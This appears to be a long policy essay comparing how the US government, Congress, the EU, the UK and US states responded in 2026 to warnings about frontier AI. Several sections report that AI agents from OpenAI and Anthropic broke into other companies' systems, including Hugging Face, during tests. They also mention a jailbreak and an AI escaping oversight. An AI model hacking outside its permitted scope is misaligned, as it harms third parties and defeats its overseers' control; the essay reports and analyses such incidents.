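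The administration finished the review framework in August, about four months after the Mythos briefing. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House briefed the companies on the framework but does not plan to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models qualify or whether a developer has cooperated.

The framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download, regardless of their capabilities. In July, more than 20 companies had urged the administration to preserve access to these models, arguing that restrictions would hurt small businesses and leave power with a few developers. But an open-weight model with Mythos's capabilities would avoid review, and its developer could not recall the copies if someone later discovered a danger.

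### Two weeks of export controls

The government's fastest binding action began with a tip from Amazon, which both competes with Anthropic and invests in it. In June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing the models.

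The administration responded with export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to American technology. Anthropic couldn't screen out foreign users and employees in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), White House officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. The Commerce Department then restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 approved organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls altogether four days later.

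The government recognised the problem, decided how to respond and carried out its decision in less than a month. As a result, Anthropic blocked the jailbreak and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The government then asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to approved organisations. OpenAI complied, although it had not planned to limit them. It may have felt some pressure to agree after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

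The controls also hurt bystanders. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm with developers in Canada, sued the government, claiming the controls threatened its existence. Four House members from both parties asked what legal basis the controls had. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, complained that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself".

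The administration was in a separate fight with Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products after a dispute over military uses of Claude (Lau and Frame, 2026, *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge later ruled that this was unlawful retaliation. There is no evidence that the June controls were also retaliation. But the government had published no standard for withdrawing a model, so it could not show that it would have treated another company the same way.

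### The July break-ins and the bills that followed

In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers during tests. OpenAI later called its incident a "warning shot". The incidents were the kind of focusing event that Birkland studied, and advocates had proposals ready.

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on the day OpenAI accepted responsibility. Two days later, House members introduced two more bills. The fourth bill in the table came in September.

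| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act, 21 July | Warner (Democrat) | Set up testing of frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow them, suspend them or shut them down |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, and let the commerce secretary restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
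| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 23–24 September | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until a new department has set safety rules |

The incident brought more attention to the FRONTIER Act but did not produce it. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published an earlier version on 4 June as part of a 269-page draft on AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the sponsors split the draft into eleven bills because a single bill of that breadth might have gone to eight House committees. The House Science Committee approved its share of the bills in July, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, was waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

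The break-ins therefore moved AI up the congressional agenda within days, but decision-making stopped at the first veto point. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the administration was considering a new body to vet AI models, based on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. OpenAI had not yet identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face break-in, so the idea probably came more from concern about Mythos than from that incident.

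In August, Bernie Sanders urged the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development, and Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings with AI executives.

### September's warnings and the replies

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years working at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build systems that improve themselves. Four days later Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him.

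Lawmakers had heard such warnings before, including in William Saunders's 2024 Senate testimony, but this time the reaction was much larger. Dozens of lawmakers had new proposals, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times. Josh Hawley's Senate subcommittee opened an investigation of OpenAI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now".

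Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had a mixed reaction. He said on television, "This is scary stuff", and hoped to make progress with Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks. But he also shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated his resignation with non-profit groups that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own.

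Johnson warned on 13 September that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He preferred that members meet with AI executives instead. The next day Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that he also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

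Trump meant that remark as a reason for suspicion. But if the rules really would ruin the companies, asking for them would go against their own interests and make the warning more credible, though Amodei did not expect the rules to ruin them.

The most alarming weeks of the year for AI coincided with the campaign season, when Congress does least. When Congress returned from its summer break on 14 September, the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. He had already ruled out hurried legislation, and the House left without passing any of the frontier bills.

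Sanders and Casar introduced their ban on 23 and 24 September, the week after the House was due to leave for the campaign. AP reported, in a story carried by Boston 25 News, that some current employees of AI companies supported it but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's reporting threshold, and would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its rules. According to The Standard, companies could not train or modify these systems during the pause. Without an exception for repairs, that would also stop a developer from retraining a model to remove a dangerous flaw. The bill sets no end date for the pause, so a hostile Senate could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's officials.

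### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and regular talks on safety standards. AP notes that the accord left open the possibility of later regulation, although Trump had encouraged "self-policing".

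On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to call AI "Super Intelligence" in its official communications. In federal documents since then, the phrase has meant AI in general, including systems far short of superintelligence. He was still promoting the name at the end of November, when he said the financial regulator would soon make it mandatory, as Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reported.

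Five days after the signing, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump told it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" and to consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

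Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that officials expect the force's report to leave industry as the main manager of risk, and that the force's charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. The force will also review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents, which could be useful whatever one thinks of superintelligence. Clayton, who leads the force, said, "The risk of not being first is high." Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* reports that the intelligence agencies had been seeking a larger role in testing advanced models, and his appointment may give them one.

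The Justice Department formed its own task force in October and announced it two days after the election. Under its memorandum, the task force is to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, and to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It also takes over the work of an earlier task force, which the department set up in January after Trump's order against state AI laws. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the new task force's impact remains to be seen.

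Trump acted in September without accepting the warning. He called its most serious version a hoax, but within three weeks he had got the companies that gave it to promise outside audits. Public alarm and the approaching election probably mattered more to him than Coxon's arguments. A government can therefore decide on a measure before its leader believes in the danger, but that leader is likely to choose an undemanding one and enforce it lightly.

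### Why the president moved faster than Congress

In 2026 the executive branch answered each major warning within about two months, sometimes within days. Congress held briefings and produced bills, but it had not passed a law governing frontier models three years after Thune and Klobuchar introduced their bill. By September the two senators were reworking it with Cruz, and nobody had published the new text.

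A president can act quickly by using powers that Congress granted earlier for other purposes, but those powers often fit AI badly. Export controls, for example, are meant to keep technology from foreigners, but in June they cut off Americans too. Where no power fits, a president has to ask for cooperation, as Trump did with the review order and the accord. Either kind of measure is as easy to undo as Biden's order was.

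The newest warning, about encryption, shows that the executive can respond well when a remedy already exists. Shortly before 2 December, Anthropic said that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on mathematical problems that some encryption depends on. Anthropic could not yet use the attack in practice. On 2 December the National Security Agency and two other federal bodies announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer methods.

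Officials could give that advice within days because federal scientists had already published replacement methods designed to resist future quantum computers, and a June order had told agencies to speed up the change. OpenAI, Google and other large technology companies backed the guidance the same day. But implementation will take years, and Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* gives the official target date as the start of 2031.

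Secrecy made the warning hard for the public to judge. The joint statement did not name the systems affected, and The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* points out that it gave banks no timetable or technical requirements. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that "it's a big deal", but the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Security experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though businesses should still upgrade quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

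A spy scandal in the autumn also led to quick, binding action. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a woman close to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Eighteen days later the Commerce Department issued a rule barring Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. The department may have been working on it already. Still, Chatham House found in its study of past crises that governments act fastest when they can use existing laws and institutions. The United States has far more of these for keeping technology from China than for supervising its own developers.

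Congress is slow partly for reasons unrelated to AI. In June 2026 it let a major surveillance law lapse after repeated deadlocks, though intelligence agencies rely on it. The most dependable way to get a measure through Congress is to attach it to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. The bill for 2026 required intelligence agencies to test the AI they use. The House's version for 2027, which passed by only 216 votes to 212, would create a system for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department. These provisions govern the government's own use of AI, and companies mostly do not object to them.

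### The case for restraint

The best argument for what the administration did is that an accord could work faster than legislation. The companies are supposed to have hired outside auditors by the end of December, three months after the accord. No bill introduced in September could have achieved that so soon, and most had not had a hearing. If AI is advancing as quickly as Amodei says, a voluntary audit this winter might be more useful than a compulsory one in 2028.

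The Greek technology site InfoCom reports in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) that Amodei welcomed the accord but thinks promises are not enough, since one company that breaks its word could endanger the public. The two positions are compatible, because the government could use the accord while Congress writes a law. The accord becomes an obstacle only if legislators treat it as a reason to stop working on that law.

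Trump, Johnson and Clayton cite competition with China more often than any other argument. If the United States slowed down and China did not, Americans would face the same dangers from systems their government could neither inspect nor switch off. This is a serious objection to the Sanders–Casar pause, which would bind only American developers unless China agreed to something similar. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated nuclear limits with the Soviet Union. But Reagan's treaty came after decades of experience counting missiles, and inspectors have no comparable experience with AI.

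The argument is much weaker against audits and incident reports, which would take up little of a developer's time. The administration has also applied it inconsistently. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May the administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. Amodei would tighten export controls on chips to lengthen the American lead, which would give developers time to be careful.

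Johnson's warning about haste has some support from people who want regulation. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei conceded that legislation often moves slowly for good reason, because governments have grave powers. Congress also has limited capacity to write good laws quickly. The House office that drafts bills has 61 lawyers and received 5,623 requests in the first 60 days of the current Congress, up 72% in two years. Some of the bills sent to it, apparently drafted with AI, cited the wrong statutes.

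Critics answer that when Congress refused to legislate, officials made hasty decisions instead. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads an advocacy group for AI regulation, said of the export controls that replacing clear standards with improvised orders risked both America's lead and public safety. Trahan complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" who could have the newest models. The draft that became the FRONTIER Act had been public for more than three months when Johnson objected to rushing. His objection does not explain why the House held no vote on the bill over the summer, although a special session in September might well have produced bad law.

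The remaining argument is that the threat is exaggerated or that the people warning about it have other motives. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump adviser who runs a group supporting his AI policy, called the September warnings "naked political activism". Suspicion was reasonable two months before an election, and the incidents so far had done limited damage. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, thinks Congress is repeating the mistake it made with social media, when it waited for documented harm before acting.

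Doubt about the warnings is a better reason to reject a ban than to reject reporting rules. Someone who thinks the companies are exaggerating should want auditors to check, and someone who considers human extinction a fantasy can still object to AI agents that hack into businesses. The sceptics' strongest argument is that early rules tend to grow, so that a modest reporting duty becomes a licensing system nobody voted for. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the rules an expiry date. The FRONTIER draft did this with its preemption of state laws, which would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

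### What the election changed

The Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and will hold 56 seats in the Senate. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker in January, has promised to make AI a priority, so the House leadership will no longer keep AI bills off the floor. Bills can still be blocked at other points, including by a presidential veto. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, the party would need the votes of 31 Republicans in the House and eleven in the Senate.

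Legislators already disagree over which committees should write the law. Splitting the subject among existing committees slowed the Obernolte–Trahan package in the summer. Two House Democrats, Ted Lieu and Bill Foster, discussed a select committee on AI with Jeffries before the election. Jeffries declined in October to rule one out, but in November some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it because it would take work away from them. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee with the House. He lost a contest for the Democratic leadership to Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea.

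More than two dozen House members from both parties have meanwhile formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to ask contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies what happened and tell the rest of Congress. That could help Congress recognize the problem sooner after the next incident. But a caucus is an informal body and cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor.

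Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote in December, but he has not accepted her changes, and she may go ahead without him. A stricter bill would please many Democrats, but without a Republican sponsor it would have a harder time winning the votes of the four Republican senators it needs, and Trump would find it easier to veto.

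Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, was aimed at this new Congress. It suggests that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself and has delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine National Review, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Casar objected from the other side. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, and he again asked for a ban.

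A compromise with Trump would probably have to start from the legislative framework that the White House published in March. According to AP's summary, the White House asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. Democrats could agree with much of that, but none of it deals with the dangers that Coxon and Amodei described.

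The AI law with the best chance of passing in December would restrict chip exports. Johnson and Jeffries both support adding the restrictions to the defence bill, and the Nvidia scandal has given members of both parties a reason to vote for them. The frontier bills have almost no time left, because any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them and wait for committees to take them up.

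## How the EU, the UK, US states and other democracies have responded

When Congress received its frontier AI bills in July 2026, the European Union, South Korea and California already had laws that placed duties on developers of the most capable models. New York had also passed one, but Britain, which had been testing such models since 2023, had not. These governments had all heard much the same warnings, so comparing them helps show which institutions act early and what they act on.

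| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | First duties on frontier developers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | Powers began on 2 August 2026, and the first formal requests for information followed that month |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 2024, after earlier bills lapsed | December 2024 | January 2026 | The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year |
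| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | The state attorney general can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | Registration from November 2026, main duties from January 2027 | Not yet begun |
| UK frontier AI bill | Promised in July 2024 | No bill introduced | None | None |
| AI clause in the UK cyber bill | October 2026 | Still before Parliament in early December | None until ministers write detailed rules | None |

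### Europe's early start

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI by its intended use. A company selling software to screen job applicants, for instance, would have to test and document it as a "high-risk" system. The warnings are about general-purpose models, which customers can put to many uses, but the proposal placed no duties on the developers of those models.

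EU governments began discussing the draft AI Act's lack of rules for general-purpose AI in late 2021, before ChatGPT made the gap obvious. By December 2022 they had agreed on a text that covered general-purpose AI but left the details for later. The European Parliament added fuller duties to its own version in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy nearly undid this work by proposing that developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising AI company. Negotiators agreed on binding duties in December, after three days of talks.

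The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must run adversarial tests to find the model's weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These requirements also apply to open-weight models, which the Trump administration's review framework exempts. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Companies could sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they complied. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused.

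The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall over particular incidents.

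So far the Commission has only requested information. In late August its AI Office sent the first formal requests, which went to more than 30 companies according to news reports. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these companies had not published summaries of their training data and were asked about copyright and transparency. A smaller set of requests, about safety and security, went to some of the most advanced developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* points out that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which is the milder of the two forms the Act provides.

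The AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by their agents, after finding their voluntary answers inadequate. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the office had found no breach and imposed no sanction. In June, the American government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, although it had no standing power to recall them. The Commission has that power but has been far more cautious. It is probably right to establish the facts first, but its caution means nobody knows how long a recall would take.

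The EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, is not fully convinced by AI developers' warnings. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said that talk of human extinction could be part of their marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. President Trump also doubts the warnings and asked the companies for voluntary promises. Virkkunen could demand documents without first settling whether the warnings were sincere, because legislators had already set developers' obligations to the public and given regulators standing powers.

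### Foresight, slowness and luck

The EU's early start made up for its slow procedure, which took five years and three months to get from a proposal to enforcement powers over frontier models. If the EU had waited for the Hugging Face break-in and then worked at the same pace, it would not have had those powers until October 2031.

The EU AI Act got its strongest rules on frontier models partly by luck. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it was thinking about uses of AI such as job applications and police cameras. Lawmakers were able to add the frontier-model rules because the bill was still unfinished when ChatGPT appeared. A faster legislature might have passed the Act without them and then been reluctant to reopen it.

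The Act may also not cover the danger that most worries Kokotajlo and Amodei, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so some lawyers conclude that the Act did not apply. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who replied that it would apply once a model had left its test environment and affected the European market. On that reading, the AI Office can step in after an escape but could do little about a company that quietly uses an unreleased model to build a more powerful one. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and a court may have to decide whether they do.

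The EU has meanwhile postponed another part of the Act. Duties on most high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported that the package entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the duties were due to begin, and moved their start to December 2027 and August 2028.

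Critics fairly cite the delay as proof that the EU passes laws faster than it can implement them, but the delay left the duties on frontier models in place. It matters more for people refused a loan by an algorithm than for the dangers Hinton warned about. It also shows that the EU can change a law in about eight months when a deadline is close and industry wants the change.

### Britain's missing bill

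Britain should be the quickest of these governments, since its ministers can get an urgent bill through Parliament in days. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, and the King's Speech repeated the promise that July. According to the House of Lords Library, a minister said in March 2025 that the government was still refining its proposals, and by June, the Guardian reported, ministers had put off a short AI bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session. The Library also records that in December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs she was thinking about specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing bill".

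In April 2026 the UK government was still defending its original approach. Kanishka Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, replying to a question about independent safety assessments, that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. This puts the burden on the hospital or bank that uses a model more than on its developer. Narayan has since become minister for AI and attends cabinet. The government's AI update of 7 September, published after the summer's break-ins, did not include a frontier bill either.

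Britain has relied on testing instead. A minister told the Lords in June that UK AISI, the government's testing institute, had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Few other governments can match this, but the access depends on the developers' goodwill because Parliament has not given the institute a legal right to test. In October, Narayan told MPs that Britain could not rely solely on the companies to assess their own risks, and that ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to unreleased models (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

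Two parliamentary committees want to end this dependence. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator with power to impose sanctions. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee found regulators can neither test a model before release nor stop the release if the risk is unacceptable. The Commons committee that covers business and science went further, listing ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any duty to report incidents and near misses, and asking for a regulator that could pause high-risk training. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* notes that the committee wants the rules to apply while developers are still building a system. That would close the gap lawyers see in the European Act.

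Tsebelis's theory of veto players, which holds that policy is harder to change when more actors must agree, does not explain the British delay well. The EU has passed a law even though it needed agreement between a parliament and 27 governments, while a British government with a majority has only promised one, though it needed hardly anyone else's agreement. Having few veto points makes it easy for ministers to pass a law they want, but it doesn't make them want one.

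One likely reason for the reluctance is that Britain depends on models that American companies control. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece in UnHerd, Smith (2026) argues that regulation already delays British access to them. She cites a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The figures support her less than she suggests. Britain had no frontier AI law, so its delays must have had other causes, such as privacy law or a company's launch plans. Even if the AI Act accounts for the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it affected only about one release in 25. But one delayed release could matter a great deal if defenders needed that model to find flaws in their software.

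### A ban, a kill switch and a clause in a cyber bill

While ministers hesitated, backbenchers made their own proposals. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, punishable by large fines or prison. It would also require the government to restrict the "precursors" of such systems and seek a worldwide ban.

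The bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities responsible for it (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). This avoids an argument about what intelligence is, but a developer may not know whether its system meets the definition until it has built it, so the bill would have to rely mainly on its restrictions on precursors. Apart from Google DeepMind in London, few of the companies that might build superintelligence do much of their research in Britain, so the duty to seek a treaty could matter more than the ban.

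*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. Without that backing, the bill had little chance. The Commons debates backbenchers' bills on only a few Fridays in each session, when most MPs are in their constituencies. An opponent can keep talking until time runs out unless 100 MPs turn up and vote to end the debate. Some of the bill's supporters sit in the Lords and could not take part in that vote. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that the bill's second reading, its first debate on principle, was scheduled for Friday 13 November, and described the bill as unlikely to get much further. Such bills still help put pressure on ministers. On the day Sobel introduced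 his, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks.

Sobel had also tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services such as hospitals and power companies. *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed letting ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running in one, during an "AI security or operational emergency". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, put forward a similar power in the Lords and called it a "vital safety net".

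The British government rejected the kill switch. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, its reason was that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking a model at home would not stop people from building or misusing it elsewhere. The article, by an executive at a data company, adds that no shutdown power would have prevented the summer's break-ins, which began with badly configured tests. Both points are correct, but a shutdown power could still be useful for incidents it cannot prevent. If a harmful system were running in a British data centre, ministers might well want to already have clear legal authority to switch it off. The better objection is that a shutdown could also cut off hospitals and banks that rely on the same data centre, though Parliament could have dealt with that by limiting the power to particular systems.

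On 19 October, the government tabled its own AI clause for the cyber bill, less than two weeks after Parliament's autumn business resumed and about three months after OpenAI's admission. Smith thinks the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, and complains that Parliament had only one real chance to debate it. Miller, whose company sells monitoring for AI agents, finds it too weak in *Cyber security*. He describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, but says reporting near misses would remain voluntary. The MP Chi Onwurah asked what kind of incident the clause would cover, and the minister replied that he might need to answer by letter.

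Both critics could be right, because the clause leaves most of its content to later regulations. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says a consultation with industry will come first. Attaching the clause to a bill already close to passing saved the government at least a year. It also meant legislators voted on a power without knowing how ministers would use it.

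### How the prime minister changed his mind

Burnham took office in July 2026 with little apparent interest in AI. On 29 November, UK AISI wrote to warn him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*, the letter said that companies were already using AI to help build their next models, but that it was highly uncertain whether systems could eventually do this without people. The next day, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

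The letter arrived days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. Burnham said the attack's speed suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not established who they were. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who wrote that Burnham's slowness to change his view reflected poorly on him.

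The episode fits Birkland's account of focusing events and supports Vivalt and Coville's finding that officials give extra weight to advice from their own country. Amodei had published much the same warning in his essay eleven weeks earlier, but Burnham acted on it when it came from a government institute and a government department had just been attacked. The change is incomplete. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists £500 million for testing and cyber defences, the cyber bill and a new cybersecurity plan, but still no frontier bill. Burnham's most ambitious proposal is an international agreement.

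### Why American states could act

California made the first major attempt in the United States to pass a law on frontier AI. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

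Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Wiener used its recommendations in a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025, so the veto delayed regulation by a year, and SB 53 lacks the earlier bill's strongest provisions.

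New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, the week after Trump issued his order against state AI laws. She did so only after legislators agreed to replace much of the bill with rules closer to California's. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The main duties begin on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reports that companies have had to register since November.

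States could pass these laws when Congress could not partly because they have fewer veto points. Democrats control both chambers and the governorship in California and New York, and neither state has anything like the US Senate's 60-vote rule. The governor can still veto a bill, and in both states the final law was about as strict as the governor would accept. The bills were also short and dealt only with frontier models, so unlike the Obernolte–Trahan draft, they did not have to pass through eight committees. California has a further advantage because most of the leading developers have their headquarters there and can hardly avoid its laws by refusing to do business in the state.

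The states' success also reflects how little the laws demand. Anthropic could support SB 53 because the company already published much of what the law requires. The law mainly makes companies' published commitments enforceable. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Before SB 53, the group could have accused the company only of breaking a promise.

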